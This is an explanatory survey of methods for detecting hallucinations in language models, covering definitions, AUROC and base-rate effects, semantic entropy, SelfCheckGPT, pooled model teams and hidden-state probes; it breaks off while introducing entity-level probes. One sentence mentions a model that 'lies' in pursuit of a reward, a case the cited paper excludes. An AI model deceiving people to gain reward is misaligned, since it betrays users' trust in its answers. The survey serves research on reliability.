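# Detecting hallucinations in language models: knowledge errors, reasoning errors and poorly documented subjects

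## What a hallucination is and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next, using likelihoods it learned from a very large body of writing. The result usually reads well, whether or not it is true. A user who asks about a little-known novel may get an invented author, year and publisher, stated in the same tone the model uses to attribute *Pride and Prejudice* to Jane Austen. Researchers call this a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Many experiments simply count every wrong answer as a hallucination.

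Alansari and Luqman point out that older and weaker language models often produced plain nonsense, which a reader could spot. Errors in modern output are much harder to spot, so researchers build detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Software can then withhold a suspect answer, look the matter up or pass it to a person. A common claim is that detectors fail on poorly documented subjects, where the models themselves also do badly. (The usual term in the literature, "low-resource", nearly always describes a language with little training text, such as Bengali, but a subject can be obscure in any language.) Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on how hallucination and failure are defined.

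### A word with several meanings

The term "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, and its meaning in computing has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, to summarization, where it meant any statement the source did not support, even a true one. It later came to mean factual error in general. They illustrate the resulting confusion with a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want anyone who runs a test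 to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what should count as the truth.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the text in front of it. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer is wrong, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* counts it as a factual error and not a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 games on Mars and asks what the document says, "Paris" is the true location but a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. The definition is clear but awkward to apply, since it requires knowing what is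 in the training data. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it.

Researchers are far from agreeing on what "hallucination" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers on text models with the word in their titles, published at five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2021 and 2025. The word meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of them, any factual error in 40%, output unfaithful to a supplied text in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty, and that figure includes papers that acknowledged the difference but did not act on it. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Of these, 23 thought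 that researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only 4 said that their own work did so.

Some of the audit's labels look contestable. For example, it files *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues argued there against equating hallucination with factual error. But no plausible relabelling would produce a consensus, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an earlier audit of 103 publications and 171 practitioners that also found the definition drifting.

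Kim and colleagues argue for the strict reading, on which a hallucination is a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt. (This is a narrow sense of "confident"; elsewhere, a confident error is one that the model gives high probability or repeats each time it answers.) The choice of definition affects how good a detector looks. They ran 14 published methods on trivia-style questions with two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and labelled each question by how the model behaved across many rewordings, including one prompt that invited it to say it didn't know. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven detectors based on uncertainty gave a mean suspicion score of 0.57 to questions that the model never got right and on which it expressed doubt at least once, and 0.42 to errors that meet the strict definition. The methods varied widely, so this gap is only a tendency. Still,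 a detector that mostly picks out questions on which a model will say it doesn't know can score well overall while missing the errors that a reader has no cue to check.

### Where an error comes from

*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into two types by cause, which a definition alone does not specify. A data-driven hallucination occurs because training left the model's knowledge incomplete, wrong or skewed. For example, a model may name Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia because it learned to associate "capital" with the wrong city. A reasoning-driven hallucination arises while the model is producing the answer. For example, given 5 + 5 × 5, a model may add before it multiplies and return 50 instead of 30, even though its training data will have contained the correct rule many times.

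The two causes also combine. In a medical example from Zeng and colleagues, a model misclassifies a disease and then builds a diagnosis on the mistake. Each later step may follow from the one before, but the conclusion is still wrong and possibly dangerous. Someone who checked only whether the steps were consistent would find little wrong.

Zeng and colleagues attribute 88.9% of 3,499 errors on a benchmark of general instruction-following tasks to faulty logic and 11.1% to wrong facts. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, about 98% of the 1,985 wrong answers were reasoning errors. These proportions reflect the benchmarks more than the models, since a mathematics problem usually supplies the facts needed to solve it. A quiz on minor rivers or provincial officials would presumably produce mostly factual errors.

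Sorting errors by cause is hard because nobody observes the cause directly. The model that answered 50 might have slipped, or it might have learned a bad rule. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort causes into three stages (data, training and the moment of answering) but concede that the stages overlap, since gaps in the data can make unstable generation worse. The rewording procedure of Kim and colleagues comes closest to a practical test. If the model answers correctly under some paraphrase that adds no hints, it had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it. By that standard, about 62% of the wrong answers in their trivia data were recoverable when no prompt invited the model to admit ignorance, a surprisingly high share for purely factual questions. However, the model answered the typical recoverable question correctly under fewer than one in five rewordings, and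 some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

This division is easy to confuse with an older one, between factuality and faithfulness, which concerns what the answer is checked against. A factuality error conflicts with the world, while a faithfulness error, in the scheme that Alansari and Luqman adopt, departs from the user's instruction, a supplied text or the answer's own logic. They classify "5 + 5 × 5 = 50" as a faithfulness error because it is logically inconsistent, although it is also false. The categories of one division don't correspond to those of the other. If an article says that a company missed its forecast and the summary says that the company beat it, the summary is unfaithful whatever the cause. The model may have lost track of the sentence, or training may have left it with a strong tendency to pair company results with good news. A detector that compares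 the summary with the article can catch the error without identifying its cause.

### What a detector has to work with

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the question and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It then selects a token, usually one of the likelier ones, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text as input. After "The capital of Saudi Arabia is", a model might give "Riyadh" a probability of 0.90 and "Jeddah" 0.06 (the numbers are made up). Such a figure is a token probability. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole answer y to an input x as the product of these figures:

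p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the answer, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. Long answers have very small products just because they are long, so many methods average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

A low probability for the next token is weak evidence of error, because the model may be dividing probability among several phrasings of one correct fact. A false statement can also have a high probability if the model has learned it thoroughly.

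The model computes each set of probabilities by passing every token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long vector of numbers for that token, called a hidden state, and the probabilities for the next token come from the last layer's hidden state. The hidden states contain far more information than the single token the model outputs, and some of that extra information may help show whether the answer is right.

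Besides token probabilities, detectors mainly use three kinds of evidence: whether several sampled answers to the same question agree, the model's hidden states or other internal quantities, and how the answer compares with outside documents. A detector can also ask the model whether its answer was correct, and Agnimo and colleagues include methods of that sort among the 46 they tested. Only someone who can run the model can read its hidden states, so a customer who receives only text has to use resampling, documents or asking. Two of the weaknesses that Alansari and Luqman list bear directly on obscure subjects: comparison with documents is only as good as the documents, and methods based on uncertainty often fail when the model is highly confident in a wrong answer.

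### Scores, thresholds and base rates

Most experiments summarize a detector's performance in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector can reach a respectable AUROC without measuring anything about truth. Agnimo and colleagues included answer length as a baseline. On answers by Llama-2-13B that human annotators had checked against source texts, length alone reached 0.75, while the best of 46 uncertainty estimators reached 0.69. Longer answers had more room for a mistake. In the shortest fifth, 27% contained a hallucination, compared with 85% in the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the baseline fell almost to chance.

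Using a detector requires choosing a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones. The ROC curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged as the threshold changes. AUROC, the area under this curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the detector performs at the one in use.

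AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. A score is calibrated when it works as a probability, so that about 30% of the answers that score 0.3 turn out to be wrong. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Models' own statements of confidence are often badly calibrated. When Kim and colleagues had models attach a percentage to each answer, models from several families gave high percentages to wrong answers. Poor calibration matters most when a threshold chosen on one set of questions is used on another, where it can let through far too many wrong answers. Alansari and Luqman count this sensitivity among the main limits of uncertainty-based detection.

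Even if a detector's threshold flags the same share of wrong answers and the same share of right ones on every subject, it can let through more errors on a harder subject because the base rate, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, is higher. For example, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Given 1,000 answers from a subject that the model handles well and 1,000 from one that it handles badly, it would miss 20% of the wrong answers in each set, and so let through more errors in the second.

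| | 200 of 1,000 wrong | 700 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 560 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 | 60 |
| Wrong answers passed | 40 | 140 |
| Right answers passed | 640 | 240 |
| Total passed | 680 | 380 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 6% | 37% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. It passes 20% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, so the odds that an answer is wrong are four times lower once it has passed. In the first column the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, which means 6% of the passed answers are wrong. In the second, the harder subject, they fall from 7 to 3 to 7 to 12, and 37% of the passed answers are wrong. To reduce that to 6% with no more false alarms, the detector would have to catch about 685 of the 700 wrong answers instead of 560. Its flags are more reliable on the harder subject, where 90% of flagged answers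 are wrong, compared with half in the first column.

None of this has to change the AUROC. Suppose the detector's only output is whether it flags an answer. If one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, only the wrong one is flagged in 64% of pairs. The two are tied in another 32%, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.80 in both columns. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that AUROC keeps the same probabilistic meaning whatever the balance between the two classes. The drawback, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes, is that the ROC curve is little help in judging how far to trust a given flag or pass.

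The same problem appears when errors are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in medical imaging, simulates a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32. Average precision, closely related to the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), summarizes the share of flagged cases that are real as the threshold changes. It depends on the base rate, which can make comparisons misleading. A useless detector that gives every answer the same score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so it would appear to improve from 0.20 to 0.70 between the two columns of the table.

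The example assumes that the 80% and the 20% stay fixed. On a real obscure subject, the model's wrong answers may resemble its right ones more closely, which would shift both figures and lower the AUROC. If more errors go undetected on such subjects, the model may be making more errors, or the detector may be worse at telling them from right answers. Distinguishing these explanations requires both the AUROC and the base rate.

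## Semantic entropy: comparing several answers to the same question

When a model hasn't learned the answer to a question, it will often give a different one each time someone asks. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

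### From ten answers to one score

To get varied answers, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a low temperature the answers hardly differ, and raising it makes them more varied but more often wrong. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results in between, at 0.5. The *Nature* version draws ten answers at temperature 1 and one at 0.1. The researchers treat the last as the model's actual answer and mark only that one right or wrong.

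The software then groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a much smaller model trained for that task, whose judgments matched hand labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The software has to include the question with each answer, because "Paris" is a complete statement only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

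Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that most readers would treat as the same. "BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998" entails that it launched in 1998, but launching in 1998 doesn't entail launching on 1 October. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the software put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Next, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If P(c) is the resulting probability of meaning c, the semantic entropy is

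SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

with the sum running over all the groups. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate why the grouping matters. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33.

Customers who receive only text can use a discrete version, which replaces the probabilities with each group's share of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well. Suppose ten equally weighted answers split four, three, two and one among four meanings. The score is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.28 nats, the nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. (The 2023 formula weighted all groups equally and would give 1.51, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.)

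| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Four, three, two and one | 1.28 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

Ten identical wrong answers score 0, exactly like ten correct statements of a perfectly known fact.

### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters (numbers set during training), on about 8,000 trivia questions. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83. Ten sampled answers to a question had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the signal on trivia came from grouping the answers by meaning. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. This kind of criterion is rough,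 and later re-tests call it into question.

The *Nature* experiments tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five English datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics problems. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions from each dataset and withheld any accompanying passages, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687. P(True), which shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the most likely one is true, scored 0.698. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

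A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to obscure subjects. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. The researchers extracted 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. They then averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions. This average outperformed both P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true, although P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims. With so few people, this is modest evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the method fails on poorly documented subjects.

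Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and where it makes systematic errors of reasoning or generalization. However, the AUROC of 0.790 counts every wrong answer, including the kinds they exclude.

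### Scoring a single answer

Perplexity is an older measure that needs only one answer and takes much less compute than semantic entropy. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a perplexity of about 1.13, and if every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Perplexity depends on phrasing as well as facts, and *DRIFT* (2026) cites earlier work that found it unreliable for detecting hallucinations.

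*SelfCheckGPT* also scores one particular answer, but by comparing it with other samples. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 further versions of each. They tried five ways of checking each original sentence against those versions. In the most accurate method, a language model judges whether each version supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's suspicion score.

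In the example of ten answers split four, three, two and one, semantic entropy gives the question a score of 1.28, whichever answer the user sees. An ideal SelfCheckGPT would give 0.6 to an answer that agrees with four of the ten and 0.9 to one that agrees with only one. SelfCheckGPT can therefore single out one sentence in a long passage. Plain semantic entropy can do this only after someone breaks the passage into claims.

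Human annotators found errors in 73% of GPT-3's sentences, so a random ranking would have an area under the precision–recall curve of 73.0 on a scale of 100. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the probability of the least likely token and 83.2 for average token log-probability, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does. All of these scores are high partly because errors were so common. When Manakul and colleagues looked only for grossly false sentences, and left out passages that were entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, against 38.9 for average log-probability and 29.7 for chance. They drew their subjects from the longest fifth of the Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones, so these results don't show how well SelfCheckGPT would work on very obscure subjects.

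A customer who can't see a model's token probabilities might run the text through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this as a way to save money but warns that these probabilities measure the second model's uncertainty. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, average log-probabilities from LLaMA-30B scored 75.4, barely above chance.

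### Guesses, steady falsehoods and rare right answers

Manakul and colleagues use two unfinished sentences to explain why a model's answers disagree when it lacks knowledge. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, because its training text describes him that way many times. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated samples give different ones and conflict.

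On this account, semantic entropy should work fairly well on subjects that a model has rarely encountered in training, since its guesses will tend to vary from sample to sample. It should work poorly where training has given the model a strong preference for a false answer. The model then produces that answer for the same reason that it produces "footballer", and resampling only repeats it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this on trivia and science questions with four open models. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors. This drop is largely due to the definition, which selects errors with almost no entropy. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because right answers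 sometimes vary, which can give them higher entropy than these errors. The results for methods the definition didn't target are more informative, and these methods also got worse. The AUROC of token probability fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, and that of P(True) fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing proportion of errors as models improve.

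In long answers, earlier fabrications can also make later ones more consistent across samples. Once a model has invented a university for someone, it predicts the next sentences from text that already contains the invention. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked claims by four Qwen3 models against the web and found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run. There were also almost four times as many of these later fabrications as first ones. The paper is a single-author preprint on fairly small models. Because this comparison is between false claims, it doesn't show how many would go undetected at a given threshold.

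The opposite mistake is to flag a correct answer because the model rarely gives it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Semantic entropy marks the question as doubtful even when the user receives the right variant. SelfCheckGPT can do worse, because it gives the least common answer the highest suspicion score. The rewording experiment by Kim, Gal and colleagues suggests that such fragile knowledge is common. It is reasonable to flag these answers for checking, but flagging a correct one still counts as a false alarm.

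### Sampling from several models

Pooling answers from several models can help when one has learned a falsehood, because the others may not have. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divided 40 samples per question equally among the models in a team, computed the semantic entropy of the pooled answers and took the most common answer as the team's. If one of four models repeats a falsehood ten times while the other three give the right answer ten times each, the first model's answers alone have a semantic entropy of 0. The pooled answers split 30 to 10, which raises the entropy to 0.56 nats and makes the right answer the most common.

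They built teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions covering mathematics, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and eight subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The table compares each team with its best member, which generated all 40 samples itself. A team counted as strong if its members averaged at least 70% on a separate set of questions, and as evenly matched if the standard deviation of their scores on that set was at most 5 points.

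| Kind of team | Average relative change in AUROC | Share of teams that beat their best member |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and evenly matched | +1.84% | 92% |
| Strong | +1.17% | 81% |
| Evenly matched | +0.87% | 68% |
| Chosen at random | −4.03% | 8% |

Well-chosen teams improve reliably on their best member, but the gain is small: a team whose best member has an AUROC of 0.80 would reach about 0.815. Random teams do badly because weak members give different answers to questions that the others get right, which raises the entropy of correct answers. The best member is a demanding baseline, though, since a user may not know in advance which model is best. Compared with their median member, the strong and evenly matched teams gained 5.63% and the random ones 1.34%.

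Pooling works only if the models make different mistakes, and the evidence on this appears to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of 71 models both got an MMLU question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

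These results measure different things. The 9.6% is the share of all Qwen's steady errors that Llama repeated in every sample, and those errors include ones on questions that Llama answered correctly. The 60% covers only questions that both models failed, and a multiple-choice question offers just a few wrong answers, some of them designed to be tempting. The second result is more worrying for a detector, because pooling can't expose a wrong answer that the models share.

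It is harder to establish whether pooling still helps when models share training data, since companies seldom disclose enough to measure the overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues used company and architecture as rough proxies. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Choosing models from separate companies should therefore help somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. The measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) may be a better way to choose which models to pool. It takes five answers from each of two models, compares all 25 pairings, discards those in which both are right and counts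 how often the two are wrong in the same way.

Models can also differ widely in how much they know about a specialized subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models without internet access on 305 four-option questions, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A team picked at random from such a group could easily combine strong and weak models, and this kind of mixture raised the entropy of correct answers in the random teams above.

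Till and colleagues acknowledge a related danger with niche topics, where several models that share a falsehood can outvote a single well-informed one. If three models repeat the falsehood and the fourth is right, the pooled entropy is 0.56 nats, the same as when three are right and one is wrong. They suggest giving more weight to models with known strengths, but someone would have to know which models are strong on an obscure subject.

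### Recent scores and the cost of resampling

Later tests have produced much lower scores than the *Nature* paper reported. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.825 for the best run of its own detector, which combines 31 features, including semantic entropy. These results call for some caution because *BEACON* promotes a rival method and tests it on its own benchmark, but the lower score for semantic entropy doesn't necessarily mean that either paper's measurement is wrong.

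The mixture of errors alone could produce the gap between the two papers. For a fixed set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type of error, weighted by that type's share of the errors. If the AUROC is 0.90 for varying errors and 0.45 for steady ones, roughly the values that Tan and colleagues found, the overall AUROC is 0.79 when a quarter of the errors are steady and 0.60 when two-thirds are. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap, but an AUROC for semantic entropy is hard to interpret without knowing the share of steady errors.

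The other common complaint is the amount of computation required. Ten extra answers take roughly ten times as much computation as one. Grouping them adds at most 45 comparisons in each direction, which Kuhn and colleagues found took little computation with a small entailment model. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate variant needs more, because it makes a separate request to a language model for every sentence and every sample, or 160 requests for a passage of eight sentences checked against 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues found that four samples did nearly as well as 20 at ranking whole passages, with a correlation with human judgements of 0.76 instead of 0.78. Teams of models can also save money by having cheaper models generate some of the samples that an expensive model would otherwise produce, though they still need many answers.

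*DRIFT* sets a much stricter standard, that a practical detector should need less computation than generating the answer. No method that resamples whole answers from the same model can meet it. One alternative is to train a small classifier on hidden states to replace the resampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed to obtain the signal with less computation while keeping its accuracy.

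## Probes: reading signs of error from a model's internal states

A semantic entropy probe learns to predict how much a model's answers would vary, so even a perfect one would miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Most probes instead learn to predict correctness directly, from answers that people or software have marked right or wrong. Researchers hope that a model's hidden states differ consistently between right and wrong answers, even when the wording and the token probabilities don't.

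### How to build one

To build a probe for factual questions, a researcher puts several thousand questions to a model and marks each answer against a reference. Software saves the model's hidden state at one chosen layer and token. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the marks from the saved states. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

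Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss over all answers, where the loss is −ln p for a wrong answer and −ln(1 − p) for a right one. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and training had produced weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, so p is about 0.67. The loss is 0.40 if the answer was wrong and 1.10 if it was right.

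Hidden states often have thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit quirks of its training examples. Researchers therefore test it on answers that were not in its training data. Running a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the hidden state, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to generate ten extra answers.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, set a stricter test with an early probe called SAPLMA. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing 1 with another element's number, 34. They fed each sentence to a model and recorded the hidden state at the end. They then trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning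 which chemical facts were true. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are slightly high because they come from whichever of five layers did best on the test. A similar network that used text representations from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences offered few clues to their truth.

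A few hand-picked sentences show how the probe can differ from token probability. OPT rated "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times more probable than "The world is round and rotates", which is longer and probably rarer in training text. SAPLMA scored the flat-Earth sentence 0.03 for truth and the other 0.62.

With Llama 2, the probe's accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the training data contained much more about cities and companies than about elements and animals. This would fit the claim that detectors fail on poorly documented subjects, but Azaria and Mitchell didn't measure how much training text covered each topic, and the topics differ in other ways.

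SAPLMA did worse on sentences that the model had written itself. On 245 statements by OPT, about half of them true, the best layer had an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76. The threshold of 0.5 was part of the problem, because it led the probe to classify too many statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell used a separate 30% of the statements to choose a higher threshold, about 0.88, which increased accuracy to 71%.

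### Which token to use

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied free-form answers and found that how well a probe detects errors can depend a good deal on which token it uses. Earlier probes usually used the last token of the whole response. But in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Moving the probe to the last token of the exact answer raised the AUROC on trivia answers from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B Instruct, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The method needs a language model to find the exact answer within the response.

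A probe that works on one kind of task may be of little use on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. In most pairings the probe did better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5), but it rarely beat a score computed, without any training, from the token probabilities of the exact answer. Transfer worked better between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

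The repeated falsehoods that semantic entropy misses also seem hard for probes to detect, though the evidence is indirect. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained additional probes to recognize patterns among them. Across four models, these probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90. For questions where at least half the answers were the same wrong one, the AUROC was only 0.59–0.67. These scores measure how well the probes recognize each pattern, so they don't show how many of the repeated errors an ordinary probe would miss.

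Even so, a probe can sometimes use hidden states to identify a right answer that the model seldom gives. When the researchers used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once.

### A signal before the answer

Some of the signal is present before the model writes anything. On the same trivia questions, probes that read the hidden state at the end of the question had AUROCs of 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. A warning at this stage would let software look the matter up or decline to answer, instead of checking the answer afterwards. The warning can't be perfect, because with random sampling the same hidden state can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

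Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, studied this early signal one fact at a time. They started with 1,000 each of football players, films, cities and songs and took facts about them from Wikidata, an open database. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and trained a linear probe on the hidden state of its last token. The probe's AUROC was about 0.90 on two Gemma 2 models. On Pythia, a family of models researchers use to study the effects of size, it was 0.55 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.84–0.86 for three larger ones.

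These scores probably overstate how well probes would catch wrong answers, because Tamoyan and colleagues didn't grade what the models actually wrote. They checked where the correct answer's tokens ranked in the model's predictions. A fact counted as known if more of those tokens were among the 500 most likely than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. A model could therefore "know" a director whose name it ranked 400th and would almost never write. They also left out facts that fell between the two groups, which makes the groups easier to separate. The trivia results of 0.76 and 0.77 are a better guide because they come from answers the models actually gave.

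The probe seems to detect more than whether a name is familiar. For 1,865 of the 3,669 entities (the players, films, cities and songs), Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and failed to recall at least one other. A probe that registered only familiarity would have trouble telling the recalled facts from the rest. The actual probe may still depend partly on the type of question, since some types of fact are easier to recall for almost any entity. The distinction between familiarity with a name and recall of a particular fact matters for obscure subjects, where a model might recall which country a town is in but not who founded it.

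Context can weaken the signal. Putting an unrelated sentence before the prompt lowered the AUROC on Gemma 2 2B from 0.896 to 0.871, and putting a question there lowered it to 0.856. Adding other facts about the same entity lowered it to 0.771, which is a problem in practice because people often ask several questions about one subject.

### Flagging names and dates in long answers

A reader can't tell from a single score which parts of a long answer to doubt. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on what they call entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

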